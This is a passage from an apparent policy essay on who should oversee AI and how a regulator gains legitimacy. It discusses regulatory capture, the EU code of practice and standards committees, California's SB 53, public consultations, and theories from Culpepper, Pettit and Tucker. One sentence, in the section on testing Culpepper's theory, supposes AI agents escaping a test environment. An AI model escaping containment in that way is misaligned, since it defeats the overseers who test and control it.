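The most plausible explanation is that state governments, helped by organised groups, defeated preemption in Congress, and that public opinion made their position safe to take. If opinion had been the main force, Congress should also have passed federal safety rules, which are at least as popular as the states' right to regulate. But blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so the lack of federal rules doesn't prove that opinion had no influence. Senators may have worried about future attack advertisements about children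 and chatbots when they voted, in which case voters influenced the result even though they weren't following the issue.

Politicians respond to what they think voters care about. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, published in spring 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in the midterms, while 93% expected inflation to be. Given the polls at the time, they were right. Navigator's October figures suggest that staff might answer differently now.

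### Caring about AI without caring who oversees it

Preemption was a dispute about which level of government should oversee AI. Officials fought hard over it because their own powers were at stake, but that doesn't show that voters cared about it. None of the polls above measures how much people care about who oversees AI, as distinct from how much they care about AI itself, and the indirect evidence suggests they care little about who oversees it.

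Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment comes closest to measuring how much the issue weighs with voters, because respondents had to trade one feature of a proposal against another. They gave far more weight to whether the proposal aimed at safety than to whether government or firms wrote it. When Navigator asked Americans for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose its effects on safety and security, 35% its effects on the economy, and 35% its effects on society. A person could share any of these concerns and not care whether a federal agency or a panel of experts oversees AI.

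By a rough estimate from Navigator's figures, about 7% of Americans both put AI among their top five issues and trust a new federal agency to oversee it. This assumes that the 21% who put AI in their top five trust such an agency at the same rate as everyone else (33%). On the same assumption, the figure for independent experts, whom 48% trusted, is about 10%. People who care about AI may well have firmer views about its overseers, so the true figures could be higher, but neither can exceed 21%. Even these people might not change their vote if a candidate proposed a different body.

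Bores sees an opportunity in this. He told Gioino that voters already have an answer on issues such as Medicare, but that on AI even the questions are still "up for grabs". A campaign could in principle make the choice of overseer matter to voters, as Andrew Jackson's did for the Bank of the United States in 1832. Researchers could measure how much it matters now by asking people to choose between hypothetical candidates who promise equally strict AI rules but different bodies to enforce them, and who also differ on taxes, health care and party. If the enforcing body made little difference to those choices, premise 4 would fail for every proposed institution, even if voters considered AI itself a high priority.

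## Whether insiders design the institutions when voters are not watching

If voters won't reward or punish candidates over which body oversees AI, other people will make the choice. In his influential book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that when voters ignore a technical subject, organised business usually gets the rules it wants. If this holds for AI, politicians could respond to the public's wish for oversight by creating an institution that suits the companies it oversees.

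### Culpepper's argument

Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. The rules differed widely, but in each country the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against strong opposition. Neither the party in power nor the alliances between interest groups explained the differences.

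His explanation has four steps:

- Few voters pay sustained attention to the issue, so politicians gain little by mastering it.
- The issue is technical, so legislators and journalists defer to people who understand it, and many of those people are managers.
- Managers' organisations can lobby continuously, and governments invite them onto the committees that draft the rules.
- Their opponents, such as reforming politicians and activist investors, have no comparable resources unless voters become interested.

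Culpepper calls bargaining among insiders when voters are not watching *quiet politics*, and in his account campaign donations matter much less than lobbying capacity and deference. The review *Quiet politics* (2011) picks out a Dutch example from his book. In 1997 a committee led by a former chief executive wrote a voluntary code on how companies should be run. Listed companies, pension funds and the stock exchange were represented on it, but trade unions were not. Dutch companies ignored nearly all of its forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper pointed out that the managers succeeded in their main aim, which was to keep their defences against takeovers.

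The theory also predicts that business loses its advantage as voters start to care. Executive pay is Culpepper's main example. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, describe how executive pay became a public issue in Switzerland after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and people learned what managers of failing companies earned. In 2013 Swiss voters approved an initiative against "fat-cat salaries" with 67.9% of the vote, despite business campaigning against it.

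AI oversight is technical, and until recently few voters paid attention to it, but the theory works best when business is united. Culpepper (2021) adds in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that expert committees favour business with little challenge unless businesses disagree, and that large technology companies now often lobby for themselves instead of through associations. AI companies do disagree. For example, OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides in Alex Bores's primary. The theory therefore gives a clear prediction only for rules that all the large developers want or all oppose.

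It also predicts who wins, which doesn't show that the public loses, because managers sometimes want rules that would serve everyone. A critic who claims that insiders have turned an institution against the public needs the narrower idea of capture.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they are meant to control. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set three requirements for anyone who alleges it. The critic must first give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The critic must also show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

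These requirements rule out much of the familiar evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created America's first federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to favour the railroads. Evidence that an industry profits from a rule is not enough either, because every regulation leaves somebody better off.

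Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it would without the industry's influence. They suspect weak capture is common and don't think it justifies abolishing an agency.

The hardest requirement is the account of the public interest. Engstrom (2013) notes that a claim of capture depends on a difficult comparison with the policy that would otherwise have existed. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to make this manageable is to identify the public interest from laws that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That helps more in Europe, which has an AI Act, than in the United States, where Congress has passed few AI laws.

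A strict definition is also useful because accusations of capture often come from whoever lost. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* tests this with 41 US Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents. Groups that took part in the same process disagreed about whether it was captured, even when they were given the same definition, and those that failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say it was.

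### How AI companies try to influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of industry influence on American AI policy. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and asked which methods of influence mattered most.

The experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews. This means getting officials to see the subject in the industry's terms, for example as a race against China that regulation would lose. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence through academic research in 10. Companies pay for much of that research and own the computers it needs. Nine interviews covered companies' control of information about their own models. The experts mostly feared that industry would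 get weak rules or none. Only three interviews raised the classic worry about regulatory capture, that large firms will welcome heavy regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals.

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and none suggested that companies were trying to capture it through the structure of institutions. There were few institutions to shape at the time, so this finding may no longer hold.

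Wei and colleagues did not interview anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they found some of the experts through people they knew. The interviews show what well-placed observers believed. Those beliefs are a reasonable guide to the methods companies use in private, but a poor guide to whether the methods worked.

Later research has added examples without settling that question. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Its definition of capture is much looser than Carpenter and Moss's, since it includes companies breaking existing laws and spreading the argument that regulation stifles innovation. Many of the instances would count at most as attempted capture. Birhane and colleagues accept that they have not measured the extent of capture.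 Testing for it requires following a particular text from draft to draft.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and also requires the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code has a simpler way to show it is obeying the law.

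The European AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, which began in September 2024. About a thousand people from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part. The chairs based their first draft on an open consultation and a workshop for companies that make the models, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act itself gives these companies the leading role and everyone else a supporting one, so Europe's legislators had already decided that the companies would have more say.

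Critics thought the imbalance went further. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

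The text changed in a direction companies wanted. In the third draft, from March 2025, the chairs moved several risks into an appendix of voluntary measures. Civil society participants protested in a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the moved risks included those to fundamental rights and the use of AI to make sexual images of children or non-consenting adults.

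The Act is a good guide to the public interest here, because it names fundamental rights among the things it protects and includes harm to them in its definition of systemic risk. By that standard, the third draft moved away from the public interest. Lobbying papers also provide evidence of intent. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper in early 2025. Another lobbying paper, the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to "overly prescriptive" rules.

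Nobody has proved that the lobbying caused the change. The chairs may have had their own reason, since the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and people can make abusive images with much weaker ones. The US government was also pressing the Commission, in a letter from its mission to the EU. Meta, whose intentions are the best documented, refused to sign the final code of July 2025. By March 2026 the code had 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of them may have got what they wanted where Meta did not, but we can't tell from who signed and who refused which passages the companies changed.

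The final text also restored some of what the third draft had lost. It names four risks that makers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of AI. These companies must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports complaints from industry that the code was too strict and from civil society that it was too deferential. Criticism from both sides is weak evidence of balance, because each side would probably have complained about any text that didn't give it everything. The evidence shows that companies had heavy influence, which is consistent with weak capture. It doesn't support strong capture, because it is hard to imagine the public being better off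 with no code at all.

### The standards committees

The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, depend on technical standards that are even further from public view. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is doing the work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that once the EU cites a standard in its official journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. An engineer who helps decide what counts as adequate testing therefore helps decide what the Act demands.

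More than a thousand experts in five working groups have contributed to the standards, roughly as many people as worked on the code of practice. But universities and civil society had a visible part in the code, while *Regulating AI Agents* describes the standards committee as drawn largely from industry. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that the committee's standards will favour large companies over citizens and small firms. The committee can adopt international standards directly, and an international group began writing AI standards in 2018, years before the AI Act existed. People who want to read a finished standard usually have to buy it. The European Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in free access to such standards, but the international standards bodies have challenged this in a further case.

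This committee comes closer to Culpepper's theory than any other place where insiders shape AI oversight. It is technical and little known, and companies can afford to send staff to meetings for years. But capture would be harder to prove here than for the code. Critics of the code could compare four public versions and point to a paragraph that had moved, while an outsider studying the standards would need the successive drafts, the committee's records and a list of who employed each expert. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected companies of deliberately slowing the standards work, but one person's suspicion doesn't establish intent.

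### California after the veto

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also ran an AI start-up and had publicly opposed the bill. The group released a draft in March 2025 and invited comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), records more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. Industry therefore sent at most half of them, a far more even mix than in most lobbying.

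The report summarises the comments and explains how the group dealt with them, but doesn't attribute them to people or companies, because the feedback form promised privacy. That promise may have encouraged people to be frank, but it also makes it impossible to check whether a particular company's request led to a particular change.

The state legislature then passed SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. An earlier version also required them to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. The academics had recommended outside assessment of AI models, and Americans trust independent experts more than any other overseer, so by either measure the change moved the bill away from the public interest. Several companies had lobbied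 against the bill. But legislators had just seen the governor veto a stricter one, which gave them their own reason to ask for less, so again there is no proof that the lobbying caused the change.

SB 53 fits another of Wei and colleagues' findings better. Some of their experts expected companies to write their own safety policies and then persuade governments to adopt the same approach. Anthropic already had such a policy when it endorsed SB 53, which in effect makes publishing one a legal duty for its largest competitors too. Legislators may have copied a good idea or accepted the companies' view of what a safety rule looks like, and the text of the law would be the same either way.

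### Who answers when governments ask

Governments could counter the influence of insiders by consulting the public. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three consultations on AI. The American one, in 2024, was about open models, whose inner workings anyone can download. Colombia's, also in 2024, was about a national plan for adopting AI ethically, and Australia's, in 2023, was about how to support responsible AI. The shares for Australia in the table cover the 447 responses that the government published.

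| Country | Responses | Per million people | From individuals | From firms | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 326 | about 1 | 74% | 9% | Issued a report that mentioned the consultation but not how it had affected the contents |
| Colombia | 73 | about 1.4 | 1% | 25% | Issued the final plan six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure intact |
| Australia | 510 | about 19 | 36% | 24% | Issued a detailed response five months later and set up a temporary expert group |

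Universities and other academic bodies sent 58% of the responses to Colombia's consultation. The ministry gave people nine days to reply and first mentioned the consultation on social media when five of them remained. American officials asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents didn't try to answer them all. Australia did more, holding a town hall for 345 people and a series of round tables. Its consultation overlapped with the final report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part.

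They conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems right for Colombia but harsh on Australia, which linked its expert group to submissions asking for specialist oversight. It is also hard to judge responsiveness by whether a government explains its decisions. The American report advised against restricting open models for the time being. Many of the individuals had wanted this, but so had Meta, which released such models.

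Even a perfectly responsive government would not have gained a mandate this way. The respondents chose to take part, so obeying them would have let 326 people decide for 335 million. A consultation can tell officials about problems they have overlooked and show what a government heard before it decided, but neither gives the government authority from the public. In Australia, the effect on policy didn't last. The government dropped its plans for mandatory safety rules in December 2025.

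The largest study of American consultations gives some reason to doubt that companies dominate them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, a tactic scholars call information capture. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many.

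Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture, but companies also lobby in private and testify to Congress. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources over three times as often as the companies did, so firms may leave the detailed argument to their associations. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information, because a developer that describes its own unpublished safety tests cites nothing but may give officials facts they could get nowhere else.

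Before the analysis, the researchers removed over 10,000 short submissions, about three-quarters of everything the agencies had received. Individuals had written four out of five of the removed submissions. Removing them made sense for a study of evidence, and regulators seem to read comments in a similar way. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Someone who writes a paragraph saying she is frightened of AI tells the agency something true about public opinion, but the agency has little use for it in that form.

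### Insiders who don't work for the companies

Carpenter and Moss allow that labour unions and activists can capture a regulator, as companies can, if they value something more than the public does and bend the rules towards it. The same three tests should therefore apply to safety researchers, philanthropic funders and civil servants.

Safety researchers played a large part in the European code. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI, chaired one of the working groups. The final list of compulsory risks includes loss of control, which concerns safety researchers far more than the general public. Rights groups also took part, but they had to fight to keep their concerns in the text. The companies' own policies already covered weapons and cyberattacks, so the researchers may have succeeded partly because they asked for things the companies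 could accept. The same small community also supplies governments with staff. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, became head of safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

Philanthropic funders pay for some of the people who write policy. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that several government roles had no public funding or needed outside money. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying through another nonprofit for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said that these advisers drew attention to future catastrophes and away from present harms. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, openly aims to reduce catastrophic risks. But nobody has traced a provision of an AI law to an adviser it paid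 for, and many people would regard preventing catastrophes as part of the public interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical staff sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely, which the foundation's critics would probably not expect.

Civil servants' influence is easy to overlook because they run the process. The AI Office chose the chairs of the European code and held the workshops for companies, and American officials decided which 52 sub-questions to ask about open models. Officials also decide which comments to act on. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments from well-funded groups only to reject them. Love argues that officials cite comments to build a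 record that will survive in court, while keeping control of the policy. Other research that Tran and colleagues review finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Both could be true, since officials can reject most of what companies ask for and an even larger share of what everyone else asks for.

Other industries could become insiders as well, even if the regulator were free of the AI companies' influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from competition. This is a prediction about a regulator that doesn't exist yet, but licensed professions have often defended their monopolies.

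### Is quiet design a bad thing?

The best defence of insiders is their expertise. Nobody can write a sensible rule for testing a model without understanding how the tests work, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials to brief legislators. Their advice mixed real expertise with points that suited the company, and the two were hard to separate. Companies' expertise is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to let them draft the rules, because some of the knowledge exists elsewhere. In Tran and colleagues' data, universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did in comments of the same length.

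Companies also lose some quiet fights. In 2025, when few voters had AI on their minds, state officials and campaign groups defeated the ban on enforcing state AI laws in the Senate, although the theory of quiet politics would predict its survival. The industry was split, since Anthropic's chief executive had publicly opposed the ban. Culpepper's later article allows for this kind of result, and discusses research on Denmark, where powerful trade unions make their own quiet deals with employers. The theory is probably more accurate as a claim that well-organised groups win when voters aren't watching, and business is usually the best organised.

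A more worrying objection is that public pressure can produce worse rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that public anxiety pushes legislators to act in haste and that, because they know they lack expertise, they turn to the dominant companies for it, which opens the way to regulatory capture. The argument is plausible for rushed bills, but a legislature that takes its time can hire its own experts, and public concern gives it a reason to pay for them.

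Business can also win when voters are watching. Morgan and Ibsen describe how German banks turned a technical dispute about how much capital they must hold into a public campaign about loans for small businesses. The EU then loosened the requirements. Swiss business leaders warned that a higher inheritance tax would drive investment away, and voters rejected the tax. The same approach failed in Britain in 2016, when large companies warned of the cost of leaving the EU and their opponents dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear".

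Business got what it wanted in the Swiss inheritance vote, as it often had in quieter fights, but this time voters made the decision, and anyone who wanted to reverse it would have had to persuade them. Dutch managers kept their takeover defences without voters having made that choice. Public attention doesn't guarantee a better design, and a little-known committee might design a good AI regulator. But that regulator would need some other source of authority, because the public would not have chosen it.

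### How to tell whether attention made the difference

Researchers can test Culpepper's theory on AI, because public attention rose quickly in 2026. They could list the provisions in AI bills that companies had publicly or demonstrably opposed, and separate the ones voters noticed, such as limits on chatbots for children, from the ones they didn't, such as who appoints the auditors. They would then compare how often the companies won in each group before and after attention rose.

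Suppose that in 2025 companies defeated 70% of the provisions they opposed, both among those voters noticed and among the rest. If by 2027 they defeated only 40% of the provisions voters noticed but still 70% of the rest, voters' attention would be the most likely explanation. If their success rate fell to 40% in both groups, the cause would more likely be something general, such as a new majority in the legislature or a split within the industry. The comparison would work best in state legislatures, which consider many AI bills every year and publish each version.

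Researchers would have to separate the effect of public attention from the effect of new information. When AI agents escape from a test environment, voters notice, but legislators also learn something about the risk and might have tightened the rules even if the news had never got out. A cleaner test would use scandals that draw attention to AI without revealing anything new about the most advanced models, such as Robodebt, which involved a crude calculation by a welfare agency.

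The prediction also depends on measuring voters' attention to who oversees AI, since they could become more alarmed about AI without paying any more attention to the design of the institution. In September 2026, when public concern about AI was near its highest, the companies and the president agreed on the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

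## What else can make a regulator legitimate

The White House Accord is voluntary, so the president and the companies could agree to it on their own authority. A regulator that can inspect a company, fine it or keep its product off the market needs a right to do so, and no electorate has voted on an AI regulator. No electorate voted on the agencies that approve medicines and license nuclear reactors either, yet few people think they lack the right to act.

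### From the voter to the agency

In a representative democracy, a regulator gets its authority through a chain of delegation. Voters elect legislators, who pass a law that creates an agency, states its purpose and limits its powers. An elected government, or a president with the Senate's approval, appoints the agency's head. The agency's officials make decisions that bind companies, and courts can overturn decisions that go beyond the law. The officials in turn answer to the legislature, which can cut their budget or abolish the agency, and legislators answer to voters.

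Under German constitutional law, an official's power should come from a decision of the legislature, and the official's appointment should trace back to a government that parliament put in office, as the legal scholar Christoph Engel explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Any interference with freedom or property needs explicit permission in a statute. A German agency would therefore need a law that explicitly allowed it to stop a company from releasing a model.

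Voters can authorise a legislature to create an agency without having a view on the agency's design. Someone who hires a lawyer to run a lawsuit authorises her to choose the expert witnesses without having an opinion about them. In the same way, a legislature may choose a federal commission over a panel of auditors even if most voters have never thought about either, so this kind of legitimacy doesn't depend on premises 2, 3 and 4 of the argument for a mandate. But an agency created this way can't claim that the public chose it, because any mandate belongs to the legislature.

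Congress has regulated new technologies for a century, as Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) show in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* It created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, which flew under separate rules. It first had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power, then set up a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, after serious accidents. Voters chose neither design, but their representatives could replace the flawed one.

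### An act of the legislature

The most familiar source of a regulator's legitimacy is authorisation by an elected legislature. Legislators have won a vote with binding authority (premise 5), and they have to pass the regulator's founding law in public, where opponents can speak and vote against it.

But legislators often give regulators power without saying specifically what to do with it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that Congress has strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals. An unelected official then makes the real decisions, and citizens "cannot vote out our unelected governors". The low salience of AI oversight makes this worse. If voters won't punish legislators for a badly designed agency, lobbyists can shape the design with little risk to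 the politicians who help them.

Defenders of delegation can reply that voters' weak control over regulators still works when politicians fear that it might strengthen. A senator who votes for a weak AI regulator has to consider how the vote will look after an accident. Courts also police vague laws, but judges are unelected too. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they would decide some of the agency's powers under a vaguely worded AI law. The reply succeeds only if the legislature says what the regulator is for and what it may do, because a statute that told an agency to "make AI safe" would authorize almost anything.

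### Results, procedures and a say

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy, chiefly in writing about the European Union. *Input legitimacy* comes from people's say in decisions, and *output legitimacy* comes from solving their problems. Voters have less influence on the EU than on their own governments, but under Scharpf's distinction, the EU can still earn some legitimacy through results, such as a working common market. In 2013 the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from the quality of the decision-making process, such as whether officials are open, competent and accountable.

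Output legitimacy is appealing for an AI regulator because a body that keeps people safe gives most of them what they want. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggested that most people care far more about safety than about who provides it.

But good results alone don't give anyone a right to rule. If a group of hackers correctly identified dangerous models and destroyed them, the public might be safer, but the hackers would still have had no authority to do it. Results are also hard to observe in this field. Nobody sees the catastrophe a regulator prevented, or the medicine a company would have discovered sooner with a model the regulator delayed.

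A supporter of output legitimacy could answer the second point by judging the regulator on intermediate results. For example, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models in 2026 list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by its American counterpart. This is checkable evidence that the British institute does its job better. Such evidence can justify keeping a lawful institution or giving it more money, but the hackers would still need permission.

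Schmidt argued that strong results can make up for weak public input, and strong public input for weak results, but that good procedure can't make up for weakness in either. For example, wide participation in drafting the European code of practice didn't give the code the authority of a law. Bad procedure, such as secrecy or corruption, undermines both public input and results.

Experiments can partly answer whether people value a say for its own sake. Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation?*, tested this with 98 people, mostly students, at the University of Trento in Italy. Participants earned 100 units of money by moving sliders on a screen. The experimenters then asked them to pay a tax of 30 units, and told them that nobody would check whether they paid or punish them if they didn't. The tax would go to public bodies on a list of ten, which ranged from the Red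 Cross, acceptable to nearly everyone, to the army and the tax authority, acceptable to few.

By default, a random draw picked the recipient. Three alternatives used participants' preferences instead, giving all the money to the most popular body, splitting it among the top three, or dividing it among all the bodies in proportion to their support. The average participant paid 4.3 units of tax under the random draw, 8.2 when the most popular body received everything, 10.9 when the top three shared, and 11.5 when the split was proportional. Participants would also give up between 4 and 5 units, on average, to avoid the random draw.

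Participants wanted a say mostly to get the results they preferred. They also guessed which three bodies would be most popular. For each of those three that they personally approved of, they offered about 1.4 units more to leave the random draw. Someone who approved of none offered about 1.1 units, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample this size.

Engel and colleagues also conclude that having a say has a small value of its own. Their main evidence is that the differences in tax between the four arrangements stayed exactly the same after they controlled for how many of the expected favourites each participant approved of. But that number is the same for a given participant under every arrangement, so controlling for it could not have changed the differences, whatever people's motives were. Better evidence comes from another of their analyses, in which people who approved of few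 recipients raised their payments about as much as people who approved of many, although 98 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The experiment measures perceived legitimacy, and paying a small tax in a laboratory is very different from obeying an AI regulator. Still, it is a reason for designers of institutions not to expect too much from participation. People who get a vote on an AI regulator may think better of it mainly because they expect the vote to produce rules they like. Earlier research that Engel and colleagues review suggests the same, including an experiment in which people who voted against enforcing a tax were very likely to evade it after losing.

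### Promises that politicians would break

The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone defended independent regulators as a remedy for the short horizons of politicians who face elections. A government may sincerely promise to keep prices stable or to treat foreign investors fairly, and then find it useful to break the promise before a vote. Investors foresee this and don't believe the promise. The government can make its promise credible by handing the decision to officials it can't easily overrule. Majone thought that democracies could legitimately do this for policies that can make everyone better off, but that majorities should decide on redistribution, because one group's gain is another's loss.

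AI safety has a similar commitment problem. A government can promise to hold back any dangerous model until testers are satisfied, but it will be tempted to make an exception if the developer is a national champion, a rival country is catching up or an election is near. Transformer reported that in 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after a struggle between the president's advisers in which the government's own technical evaluations seem to have had little influence. According to the same report, the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff then pressed the department to work with Anthropic to reopen access. They may have been right, but an outsider couldn't tell whether the evidence or the lobbying had changed.

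In a 2006 article on the EU's democratic deficit, Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix objected that few policies make everyone better off. Most regulation creates winners and losers, so insulating it from politics takes political choices away from voters. This objection is serious for AI because an agency that delays a model imposes costs on the developer and its customers to protect other people, and it has to decide how much risk is worth how much benefit. An agency that restricts downloadable models helps the companies that keep theirs closed.

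Tucker adds that commitment problems occur throughout government, so the argument could justify handing nearly everything to independent agencies. He would therefore restrict insulation to purposes that have wide support and leave big choices about distribution and values to elected politicians. For AI, this might mean that legislators decide how much risk is acceptable and an insulated body measures whether a model exceeds that level. This division is workable for measurable risks, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks, but much less so for harm to fundamental rights.

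### The power to object

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit described freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, even that of someone kind. He argued that public power is compatible with freedom if the people it affects can force those who hold it to consider their interests. Elections help, but a majority can ignore a minority, so people also need to be able to contest particular decisions before courts, ombudsmen and other impartial bodies. Pettit compared the people to the law's authors when they vote and its editors when they contest decisions.

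Letting people challenge decisions suits regulators well, because nobody can anticipate every decision an agency will make, but someone will usually notice a bad one. It also makes low public attention less of a problem. The whole public doesn't need to follow an AI regulator if a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system, or a campaign group representing her, can challenge the regulator's decisions.

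In practice, those with the most money and information bring most of the challenges to a regulator's decisions. A developer facing a fine of billions will go to court. The European Court of Justice lets individuals challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only in narrow circumstances, so a citizen who thought the Commission had been too lenient with a developer probably could not bring a case. If mainly companies can challenge decisions, the right to do so can help them weaken a regulator while looking like a safeguard.

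Pettit could reply that this is a reason to widen access, for instance by giving campaign groups a right to sue, paying their legal costs and making regulators publish their reasons. Such measures would help, but even perfect access would only complement authorisation, because a right to object to a body's decisions doesn't explain why the body was entitled to make them.

### Tucker's tests

Tucker combined several of these ideas in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He starts by rejecting expertise as a reason for independence, because experts could simply publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. He accepts only the need for credible commitment, and then only under strict conditions. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. A legislature should hand a policy to an agency insulated from everyday politics "only after wide public debate", and only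 if all of the following are true:

- It can specify the goal.
- Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
- Politicians would have trouble committing credibly to the policy.
- The agency's tools are likely to work, and experts outside it can judge its performance.
- The agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power.
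- The legislature can oversee both the agency and the wider policy.
- Society can give the officials enough prestige that they will care about their reputation for meeting the goal.

He also argues that a committee of equal members serving long, staggered terms should make policy, and that no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. He thinks the agency should publish how it will use its discretion, and should not bring criminal prosecutions or impose ruinous fines.

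These tests apply to agencies insulated from both the government and the legislature. An agency that fails them can still be legitimate if elected politicians control it day to day and answer for what it does. Tucker complains that the degree of insulation is seldom chosen on principle. In slides from 2023, also titled *Unelected Power*, he describes it as the "result of balance of forces and incentives".

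### A debate that few people follow

Tucker's demand for wide public debate looks impossible to meet for AI oversight, if "wide" means most people take part. Polls suggest that many people have no firm view on who should oversee AI, and nobody can make them form one.

But central banks, Tucker's main example, would struggle to pass that version of the test too. The British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates five days after winning the 1997 election. Its manifesto had promised to free such decisions from short-term political manipulation but had not said plainly that the Bank would make them. Parliament passed the law for this the following year. Few voters can have had a view on the makeup of the committee that now sets rates.

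Tucker's essay describes a more modest requirement, a debate "centered on the elected legislature". Legislators would publish the alternatives, explain why the agency needs insulation, and defend their choice against opponents who have had time to organise. Low public attention makes this harder but not impossible. If only lobbyists take part, however, the debate would formally meet the requirement while insiders designed the institution.

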